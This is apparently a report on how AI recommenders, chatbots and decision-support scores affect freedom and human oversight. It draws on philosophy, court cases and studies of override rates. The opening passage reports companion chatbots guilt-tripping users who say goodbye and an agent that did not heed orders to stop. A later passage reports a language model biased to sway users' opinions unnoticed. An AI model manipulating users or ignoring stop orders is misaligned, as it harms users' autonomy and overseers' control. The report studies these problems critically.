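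The researchers then tried these tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 US adults. The most effective ones increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. The baseline was probably low, since most people stop writing once both sides have said goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

All of these users could have closed the app, whatever the chatbot replied. But many people say goodbye before they leave, and a companion app passes that message to the model, as OpenClaw did with Summer Yue's orders to stop. The app could instead treat a goodbye as a request to end the session and answer with a short farewell. One of the six apps, a wellbeing service called Flourish, used none of the tactics.

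## When does a recommendation begin to constrain free choice?

A companion chatbot that tries to make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye doesn't stop her from closing the app. Whether it makes her less free depends on what freedom is, and philosophers have rival answers. They rarely disagree about whether a locked door limits freedom, but they disagree a great deal about recommendations, which a person can formally always refuse.

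### Four accounts of freedom

On the simplest account, people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this "negative" liberty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains. A recommendation doesn't reduce this kind of liberty, because a driver whose phone suggests the ring road can still take any other road, and nobody forces a viewer to watch the next video.

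Critics of this account give the example of a slave whose master happens to leave him alone. On Berlin's definition the slave is largely free, and he becomes freer as he learns to keep his master in a good mood. Philip Pettit and other philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, therefore define freedom as non-domination. A person is free if nobody has the power to interfere in her affairs arbitrarily, meaning without effective control by known rules or by the people affected. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit writes that someone who escapes interference through luck or caution may still be subject to another's power.

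Opponents have argued since the eighteenth century that non-domination just means being safe from interference. Republicans disagree, because slaves with a kinder master are safer but still have a master. Similarly, a company that lets users keep a chronological feed might withdraw it in next month's update. On Berlin's definition, users lose no freedom until then, but on Pettit's they are already less free because they depend on the company's goodwill. The Dutch court order against Meta reduced that dependence, although it visibly changed only some menus and saved settings.

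Joseph Raz's account of autonomy concerns the options a person has. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. His best-known example, a man who has fallen into a pit, shows that people can lose autonomy without anyone having wronged them. Nobody pushed the man or controls him, but he can't direct his life because he has only trivial choices left.

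However, more options don't always help. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall describes "enticing" options, which people tend to take up once they have them. Some of these lead a person away from plans that matter to her, as the sirens' songs would have led Ulysses away from his. She may direct her own life better with fewer options.

The last account concerns a person's motives. Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. His example is an unwilling addict, who takes a drug because he wants it but wishes this desire did not move him. According to a summary from Pomona College, Frankfurt holds that the addict's will is not free because it isn't the will he wants to have.

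The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out the main difficulty with saying that a desire is a person's own if a higher desire approves it. An oppressive upbringing or a manipulator can shape the higher desire as easily as the lower one. If a still higher desire has to approve that one, there is no obvious place to stop. John Christman instead examines how the person came to have the desire. Roughly, it is her own if she would not have resisted the process that produced it, had she paid attention to that process.

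In *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) combine several of these ideas, arguing that a person is fully free only if nobody dominates her and she has formed her beliefs and values competently and without undue influence. This standard is demanding, but it explains why a person may have a complaint about software that has never blocked her from doing anything.

### Nudges, hypernudges and manipulation

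The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or much altering the financial incentives. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges its customers towards fruit. They add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. A box that a website has already ticked meets this condition if one click clears it. If clearing it takes six screens, the website is using what Sunstein calls "sludge", deliberate difficulty that discourages people from choosing something.

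The cafeteria's fruit stays in the same place for everyone, but software can use large amounts of data to rearrange the choices for each person, and keep rearranging them as the person responds. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung called such software a "hypernudge".

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, doubt that being continuous and personalised makes a hypernudge different in kind from other recommendations. They think it can be objectionable because of the amount of nudging and accompanying problems such as secrecy.

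The number of notifications matters more than Thaler and Sunstein's condition of easy exit suggests. Suppose a woman wants a day away from a video app, and it sends her 20 notifications. If she has a 95% chance of ignoring each one, independently of the others, she has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of ignoring them all. Each notification meets the condition because she can dismiss it in a second, but she will probably give in to at least one.

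Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on how people decide, which distinguishes it from persuasion and coercion. A car dealer who wants her staff to work late can persuade them by pointing out the extra commission. She can also coerce them by threatening their jobs, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. In both cases, they know what she is doing and decide accordingly.

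One example is a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they tempt him openly, and he can resist or give in. But if they secretly arrange for him to see articles about the calories in alcohol, they manipulate him, even though he agrees that he should drink less.

Sunstein objects that "hidden" is hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology of fear. Susser and colleagues reply that people don't need to know every mechanism, as long as their ordinary assumptions hold. Smokers, for example, can tell that the health authorities want them to stop. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the pictures, the public would rightly feel manipulated.

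The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises a harder problem for this account, which is that most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are difficult to miss. Susser and colleagues count them as coercion if the person can't resist, and otherwise as persuasion with bad reasons. That seems too lenient on the companion chatbot. A user may notice the guilt trip without realising that it keeps her in the app longer and that the company benefits.

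Susser and colleagues also hold that influence is manipulative only if somebody intends it to be hidden. This fits poorly with a recommender system, which may learn, without any employee knowing, that a user watches longer when she is sad. Other philosophers define manipulation by the influencer's carelessness, which covers this case better. A company that optimises viewing time and never checks how its system increases it has been careless, whatever it intended.

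### Five questions

The accounts suggest five questions to ask about any system that recommends:

1. Are real alternatives left? This comes from Raz, and from the idea that coercion removes every acceptable option but one.
2. What does refusing cost? A nudge must be cheap to avoid, and a high enough cost turns advice into pressure.
3. Does the person know of the influence? If not, she can't take it into account when she decides.
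4. Can the person still judge without the system? Raz requires suitable mental abilities, which people can lose through disuse or never develop.
5. Did the system shape the person's aims? Frankfurt and Christman show why satisfying a desire doesn't always serve the person who has it.

Pettit's concern applies to the answers to all five questions. Refusing may be easy today, but it matters who could make it difficult later and whether anyone could stop them.

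### A navigation app

A driver who follows her phone's directions across a city can still take any other road. If she ignores an instruction, the app works out a new route and she loses perhaps a few minutes. A courier using the same software would lose much more if the employer deducted pay for every departure from the route.

She also knows that the app is giving her advice, and she assumes that it selects routes for speed. If it sent her past a sponsor's restaurants, or down a slower street to relieve the main road, her assumption would be wrong. This would be hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense, even though she could see the whole route on the screen. A short label such as "slower route, eases congestion" would remove the problem.

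A driver who has followed a navigation app for ten years may be unable to find her way across the city when her phone dies. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) don't regard every such loss of skill as a problem. Calculators have weakened people's mental arithmetic, but people rarely need it, and calculators are very reliable. Losing a skill is worse when people still have to supervise the machine or sometimes work without it. Getting lost is a nuisance for most drivers, but an ambulance driver who gets lost could arrive too late to save a patient.

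The app has little influence on the driver's aims, because she enters the destination herself. That changes if she asks it where to eat.

### A personalised video feed

A video feed offers far more options than anyone could use, but their number alone does not satisfy Raz's condition, because he held that bad options add nothing to the value of autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this claim too strong, and Wall also argues that some people need access to bad options. Wall's point about enticement is a more serious concern, because a system that selects videos for their power to hold a viewer's attention is likely to select enticing ones.

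Swiping past a video costs almost nothing. Leaving the platform costs much more, because the viewer also gives up the people she follows there.

A viewer knows that software chooses her videos, but she usually doesn't know why it chose a particular one. Susser and colleagues describe a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which reportedly explained how the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook replied that this was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements. A teenager who sees an advertisement for a diet knows that somebody wants to sell it to her, but she can't tell whether it appeared because she felt worthless that afternoon.

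Most viewers can still judge a video without the system, but they may be less able to tell when they have had enough, because the feed never ends.

The question about aims is the most troubling for a feed. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that recommenders typically track what people click, which shows their immediate desires but not what they think of those desires. A man trying to give up computer games may keep getting recommendations for the latest ones. The feed can also create desires, and the experiment on X suggests that some of the feed's influence persists through the accounts people follow.

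Some of this influence passes Christman's test. The same system can lead one person to discover the cello and take lessons, and another to hate her body after months of weight-loss videos. The first would probably approve of how the change happened, and the second probably would not.

### A recommended medical treatment

Suppose a singer has throat cancer, and the hospital's software ranks surgery above radiotherapy because more patients like her were alive five years after surgery. The operation would probably end her career. She has a real alternative if the hospital offers radiotherapy and she can pay for it. If her insurer covers only the top-ranked treatment, she may have no acceptable alternative, even though the ranking is nominally a recommendation.

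Even if she is fully insured, a patient who refuses a recommendation may face a delay, or an awkward conversation with a surgeon whose help she will need later. She also can't easily refuse if her doctor is afraid to help her, and doctors may be punished for disagreeing. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether patients who ask for opioid painkillers might be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences.

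A patient may not know that software ranked her treatments, and the way the doctor presents the result can influence her too. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", although the odds are the same.

Unlike the driver, the singer has not lost the ability to judge for herself, because she never had the medical knowledge. She has always relied on a doctor's judgement, so it matters whether the doctor can still judge without the software. Buijsman and colleagues stress that AI systems often fail without any sign. Unless somebody designs a warning, the doctor may get no indication that this patient is unlike those in the training data.

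The singer had her aims long before she fell ill, but the software's ranking can displace them in this decision. It ranks by five-year survival because someone chose that measure. If she sees the ranking first, she may treat survival as the only thing at stake. The doctor can help her weigh her voice against the difference in survival by first asking what she most wants to keep.

### Where the accounts disagree

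The table shows what would count as a loss of freedom in each case.

| Account | Navigation app | Video feed | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Nothing, unless someone punishes a detour | Nothing | Someone blocks the other treatment |
| Non-domination | An employer can penalise detours at will | The company can change the feed or its controls at will | An insurer or hospital can withhold treatment without answering to anyone |
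| Adequate options | No usable route except the recommended one | Enticing videos crowd out worthwhile ones | The other treatment is out of reach, whoever is to blame |
| Endorsed motives | Little, since the driver sets the destination | The viewer would reject the desires that the feed has strengthened | Survival replaces the patient's own aim |

The accounts differ most over a viewer who watches four hours of videos a night and says she likes her life this way. On Berlin's account, she has lost no freedom. Frankfurt would probably agree if she wholeheartedly endorses her wish to watch, but Christman would ask how she came to endorse it. Pettit would consider the company's power over her rather than her feelings, because a person can be content and still be under someone else's power.

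Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts can cover losses that the others leave out, but they are also easier to abuse. Berlin warned that people who claim to know someone's "real" wishes may force her to follow them and call it freedom. If the viewer's friends think the feed has shaped her wishes, they have a good reason to tell her, and designers have a reason to give her better controls, but it doesn't follow that anyone may take the feed away from her.

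### The case for recommendations

Defenders of nudges point out that somebody has to arrange the setting of every choice. A surgeon must state either the survival rate or the fatality rate first, and something must appear at the top of a screen. Susser and colleagues themselves call the completely uninfluenced decision-maker a fiction.

This shows that influence alone isn't objectionable, but it doesn't excuse every influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. The man isn't excused by the fact that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another. Similarly, a surgeon has to present the figures in some order, but she can give both, and she shouldn't choose the order to get the answer she prefers.

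Defenders can also argue that advice often enlarges freedom. Rubel and colleagues describe a voter in a wheelchair who faces a flight of stairs at the polling station. Nobody is interfering with him, but he can't vote until someone provides a ramp or another way to cast a ballot. Similarly, a navigation app can let someone with a poor sense of direction drive to places she would never have attempted. A recommender can lead a reader to a book she had no way of knowing about.

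Handing over a task can be an autonomous act. Laitinen and Sahlgren, drawing on the philosopher John Danaher, argue that delegation doesn't compromise a person's autonomy if she chooses it deliberately, isn't manipulated into it, and gains time for things that matter more to her. They also warn against describing users as helpless, because this denies that they can judge the technology for themselves.

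The person's own aims can even justify some pressure. Rubel and colleagues describe how the language-learning app Duolingo sent lapsed users pictures of its mascot in tears. They suggest that hardly anyone objects, because people assume that learning a language is good for the users. They are more critical of Uber's bonus scheme, which moved drivers up tiers as they completed more rides. One driver completed 94 rides in about three days to reach the platinum tier. Both companies used psychological rewards to keep people going, but the driver was risking his health and needed the income.

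But Rubel and colleagues don't object to Uber's default setting that lined up the next passenger before a ride ended. Some drivers want to work without pauses, and removing the choice wouldn't make them freer. These examples suggest that a recommendation enlarges a person's freedom when it serves an aim they already had and they can refuse it without much loss.

### Is an off button enough?

An off button deals best with the first two of the five questions. It gives people another option and makes refusing easy, provided that they have a workable way to proceed without the system. A driver who turns off her navigation app needs road signs or a map, and a patient who rejects the software's ranking needs a doctor with time to discuss the alternatives.

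An override button does less to prevent domination if the company that provides it can also remove it. Xcel's customers could override their thermostats for six summers, until the company took that control away on a hot afternoon. An enforced legal right to the button would make users less dependent on the company's goodwill.

People won't use a stop control against an influence they haven't noticed. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that the researchers had biased for or against it. Participants tended to write what the model favoured, and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned the same way. Most would have had no reason to switch the assistant off, because only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted it.

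Switching off an AI tool also doesn't immediately restore a skill. In another study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, students used an AI tool while reviewing one another's work. When the researchers removed it, the students' comments became shorter and less specific. The study didn't follow the students for long, and they may never have learned the skill rather than lost it. In either case, switching the tool off would have left them doing the task badly.

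A biased AI system can also keep causing errors after it is removed. Vicente and Matute gave people biased AI help with classifying medical images, then took it away. In the next round, these people still made more errors than others who had never had the help. The study tested them on only one unaided task soon afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

Buijsman and colleagues expect changed values to be harder to repair than lost skills. Someone who has lost a skill may notice when she fails at something, and can practise, but someone whose values have changed will use the new values to decide whether anything is wrong. For example, a viewer whose feed has convinced her that only its kind of news is honest will see no reason to turn it off.

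Sometimes a person is also better off without an easy exit. In an example from Pettit, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A viewer might similarly want an app to lock her out of the feed until morning, even if she changes her mind at midnight. An off button would defeat the lock's purpose. Xcel also held people to an earlier agreement, but the company had written the terms and decided when there was an emergency.

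To counter influences that people can't see, Buijsman and colleagues propose "positive friction", deliberately slowing an interaction so that the user stops to think. A feed might display the question "Do you still want to watch?" after half an hour. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this is thin, and many people would probably learn to dismiss the question without reading it. To maintain people's skills, they recommend regular practice without the system, as pilots already do, or giving people a separate task rather than only having them correct the machine.

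These measures have to begin while people still have their own judgement to protect. A doctor who regularly makes a diagnosis before seeing the software's answer keeps her own judgement and can compare the two. The singer needs a doctor like this more than she needs an off button on the hospital's software.

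## When does decision support become the decision?

Decision support software gives a recommendation or score, and a human formally decides. A doctor who has formed her own view of a patient can still reject the software's recommendation, but doing so takes time and may get her into trouble. The same is true of a benefits official or a manager who receives a score. In practice, the recommendation or score becomes the decision when rejecting it would take more time or carry more risk than the human is willing to accept.

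### The price of disagreeing

Suppose software recommends whether to grant a benefit, and a caseworker may override it. She would give up to 30 minutes to prevent a wrong decision. If an override takes 12 minutes of paperwork, she overrides only when she thinks the recommendation is more than 40% likely to be wrong, because 12 is 40% of 30. If a second form brings the paperwork to 24 minutes, the threshold rises to 80%.

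Her formal power is the same in both cases, but with the second form she accepts recommendations she thinks are probably wrong, such as one with a 70% chance of error. If the paperwork took more than 30 minutes, she would accept even those she was sure were wrong.

Fear of a reprimand can have the same effect as paperwork. Suppose she thinks each override carries a 5% risk of a reprimand, and she would give up four hours to avoid one. That is equivalent to adding 0.05 × 240, or 12 minutes, to each override. If she also has to fill in one form, her threshold is 80% again, although nobody has told her not to override.

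The point at which decision support becomes the decision depends on how much more work it is to reject a recommendation than to accept it. If a reviewer had to spend 12 minutes justifying every decision, whether accepting or rejecting the recommendation, the paperwork would no longer favour accepting. She would get through fewer cases, though, and might start pasting in the same justification each time.

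She also needs a way to estimate *p*. Buijsman and colleagues warn that AI systems often fail without any sign, so she may have only a general accuracy figure to go by. If the benefits software is wrong in one case out of ten and nothing about this case looks unusual, her best estimate of *p* is 10%. An override is then worth three minutes to her, so even the single form is enough to stop her.

### Three profiles in Poland

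Polish job centres used a score of this kind from 2014 to 2019. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how front-line staff gave every unemployed person a computer-based interview, and the software assigned the person to one of three profiles. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that one question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers, and that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

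The profile determined what help a person could apply for. Profile III, for people the system rated furthest from work, gave access to the least help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and left them no right of appeal.

The government had presented the profile to clerks as advice, and they could change it. But the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Even if every change had moved someone out of profile III, which held 33% of people, less than 2% of the people in that profile would have been moved. Explanations for the low figure included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

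The figure doesn't show how many profiles were wrong. It may also miss some disagreement, because a clerk who wanted a different result could have picked different answers during the interview, and the records would then show agreement with the computer. A single question had 22 possible answers, so clerks had some room to do this.

If someone in profile III stayed unemployed, that might seem to confirm the score, but the lack of help may have contributed. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 on the narrower ground that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified which data to collect. The government abolished profiling the following year.

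### How long should a patient stay?

A US lawsuit over a similar question is still going on. It concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the public health cover that mainly serves people over 65. Gene Lokken, 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

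His estate and other patients are suing over nH Predict, software from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes how the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to predict the length of stay and a discharge date. They allege that the company used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement, and that employees had a target of keeping stays in nursing facilities within 1% of the predicted days and faced discipline or dismissal if they deviated.

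How strict such a target would be depends on how the company measured it. For one stay predicted to last 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across 50 such patients, the employee would have ten extra days to divide among them. She could give all ten to one very sick patient, but the other 49 would then have to leave on time.

UnitedHealth denies all this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not refuse it. A coordinator who can't tell whether a patient still qualifies refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who alone can refuse coverage and don't rely on nH Predict to do so. The company says the tool helps staff plan for discharge and choose dates for reviewing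 whether a patient still needs the facility, and that coordinators can set other dates if their clinical judgement calls for it.

If this account is right, the software doesn't make the decision, but it may still influence when the company asks whether to stop paying. A patient whose review falls on day 17 can lose coverage a week earlier than one whose review falls on day 24. The rule that coordinators can only approve should favour patients, because it takes one employee to extend a stay and two to end it. But a coordinator under pressure to match the prediction could refer the patient to a physician instead of approving extra days.

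The judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. The remaining claims, for breach of contract, depend on whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, as UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised. In March 2026, the *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) required the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose records, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations on this care.

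The company does not have to disclose the tool's source code or the data behind it. The code would show how the tool predicts a patient's stay. The patients' lawyers probably have more use for evidence of what happened to nurses who disagreed with the tool, which the code would not contain.

No court has yet ruled whether nH Predict decides coverage. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group again denies the 1% target and the discipline. It also notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. Certification would let the named patients sue on behalf of others. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May, the patients have until 31 December 2026 to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on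 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota postponed a deadline for expert evidence and told the parties to propose changes to the rest of the timetable.

Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over the same software. JoAnne Barrows and four other patients allege in their *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) that Humana used the software "in place of real doctors".

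### Human review at Uber

European law treats a decision differently if no human took part in it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

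The word "solely" gives an employer a reason to have a human approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their guidelines, which require the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Drivers from Britain and Portugal tested this question in the Dutch courts after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity. It said a specialist team then investigated, and two employees on the team had to agree before the company deactivated anyone. In 2021, the District Court of Amsterdam accepted this as human involvement, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic.

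Two reviewers can give more protection than one, but only if they judge separately. Suppose each would notice half of the software's false accusations. If they work independently, a quarter of those accusations get past both. If the second reviewer simply follows the first, half get through, as they would with a single reviewer. Two reviewers may also do no better than one if both look only at the data that misled the software and neither speaks to the driver.

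The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further for people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The staff who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. That protection addresses the caseworker's fear of a reprimand, but not the length of the forms she has to fill in.

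### When the score comes from another company

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts, and lenders buy these scores to help them decide whether to lend. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her data. It gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

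The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The judges were concerned about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could ask the bank to explain it, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score because it wouldn't have made a decision. The ruling doesn't ban credit scores, since one of the exceptions in Article 22 may apply. The Court left it to the German court to determine whether German law provided a valid exception.

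The Court did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with poor scores probably does. At 70% it is less clear, because the bank may be giving the score great weight or reaching the same conclusion from other evidence, such as the applicant's income. Comparing applicants who have similar incomes and debts but different scores could show which it is doing.

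In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. The proposal would make the contract exception easier to use by letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments approved it.

UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This test comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in early 2026. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

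The Act also allows solely automated decisions much more widely than before, although it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about a significant decision made this way and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved from the start, so organisations have a reason to claim that one was.

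The test could be hard to apply in cases like that of the caseworker with 24 minutes of paperwork. She reads every file, understands the rules and has full authority to reject a recommendation, yet she accepts one that she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. A regulator who checked only her training and job description would probably find her involvement meaningful. The regulator would learn more by asking how long an override takes, how many cases she must finish in a day and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the software.

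### What an override rate can show

The override rate, the share of recommendations that humans reject or change, is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show on its own whether they are really deciding. Polish clerks had a rate of 0.58%, which could mean that they were simply approving what the software recommended. But careful clerks would have had about the same rate if the software had been right 99.5% of the time.

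The table shows three invented offices that each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them. In the first, the software is accurate and the staff are careful. The other two have worse software. Staff in one are afraid to override unless the error is blatant, while staff in the other pay so little attention that they override more or less at random.

| | Accurate software | Staff under pressure | Inattentive staff |
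|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 20 | 3 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 2 | 130 | 147 |

The office under pressure let through 130 errors, but an auditor who checked only whether overrides were justified would rank it first, because all 20 of its overrides were right. To find those errors, the auditor has to examine the recommendations that staff accepted.

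A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the software may be poor or the staff may be rejecting good advice out of habit or prejudice. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and an override does not necessarily do either.

Appeals reveal errors only in the cases that people contest. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", based on the share of denials that were reversed on appeal. That share leaves out every patient whose stay the insurer approved and every patient who didn't appeal, so it doesn't measure how often the predictions were wrong. The complaint also cites a figure of roughly 0.2% for the share of patients who appeal, but this comes from a study of a different market, the insurance plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

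Better figures now exist for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility at all. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, 90 times the share given in the complaint. The insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials, and 97% of those issued by naviHealth.

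People appealed 18 of every 100 denials and won about 17 of those appeals. Nobody challenged the other 82. If every overturned denial was wrong, the number of wrong denials is between 17 and 99. It is probably well below 99, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some may win only because they send in missing documents. Even so, 17 is a lot, and the inspector general concluded that some patients had been denied care they needed.

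These figures are strong evidence against the insurers' initial reviews, including naviHealth's. They are only weak evidence about nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year before the month the inspector general studied.

An organisation can count errors less selectively by having independent experts decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the score. It can also add invented cases with known errors to the staff's work, as long as no real person's benefit or treatment depends on them. Either method shows how many wrong recommendations the staff catch, though experts can disagree about the right decision.

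To find out whether staff accept recommendations because of pressure or inattention, the organisation could let them flag any recommendation they doubt with one click that their managers can't trace to them. If staff flag 100 recommendations and override only 20, they are paying attention, but something is stopping them from acting on their doubts.

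## Do people override at the right moments?

An overseer who can reject a recommendation with one click and no fear of a reprimand may still not do so at the right moments. She may fail to notice a mistake, as the Lion Air pilots failed to recognise what was pushing their plane's nose down. She may also notice a mistake and do nothing, or override a system that was right. A remedy for one of these failures can worsen another. For example, more frequent warnings help people notice faults, but if most are false, people learn to dismiss them.

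### Twenty minutes beside a stop button

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his clothes, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

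Pressing the escalator's stop button required no expertise or permission. More than a dozen people passed the trapped man, and two of them briefly tried to help him, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). The inspector on duty was working through the station's opening checklist. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that the first emergency call came about 18 minutes after the man fell.

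Surveillance video can't show what the riders were thinking. Some may have thought he was drunk, or assumed that someone had already called for help. Others may not have known that passengers are allowed to stop an escalator. The two who tried to help had evidently seen that something was wrong, but they didn't use the emergency stop.

Bystanders often do intervene. *Escalator Safety* (City of Cambridge, 2026) reports that in June passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge stopped an escalator that had caught someone's clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt. At the end of July an escalator at Davis caught a woman's clothing, and this time a bystander pressed the stop button. The woman went to hospital (Axios, 2026). Perez also cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, though a fight is easier to recognise than a man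 whose shirt is caught in an escalator.

In Washington, a station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a passenger with a pushcart fell, according to *2026.06.05 Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), a report by the city's rail safety commission (WMSC). A handful of incidents can't establish why people act, but the manager had a clear advantage over the riders at Davis because it was the manager's job to look after the station. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight of AI doesn't arise incidentally, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. If ten employees can all halt a faulty system but none has a duty to, each may wait for another to act.

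### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. It also leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient's other results weigh against.

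People can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes, and it can persist even when people have clear evidence that the system is more accurate than they are.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias and algorithm aversion in different kinds of work. Studies of automation bias tend to involve cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where the person could in principle check the facts. Studies of algorithm aversion tend to involve forecasts, such as which students will do well or which defendants will miss their court date. Even the best forecaster is often wrong about these outcomes, so users see many errors. Time pressure and complicated tasks make automation bias worse.

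A more accurate system may make it harder for the person checking it to stay alert. Someone who checks 40 decisions a day will see nearly one error a day if the system is wrong 2% of the time, but only about one every twelve working days if it is wrong 0.2% of the time. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make an effort as AI becomes more accurate, so they may perform worse with a very good algorithm than with a mediocre one.

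### How overriding can add errors

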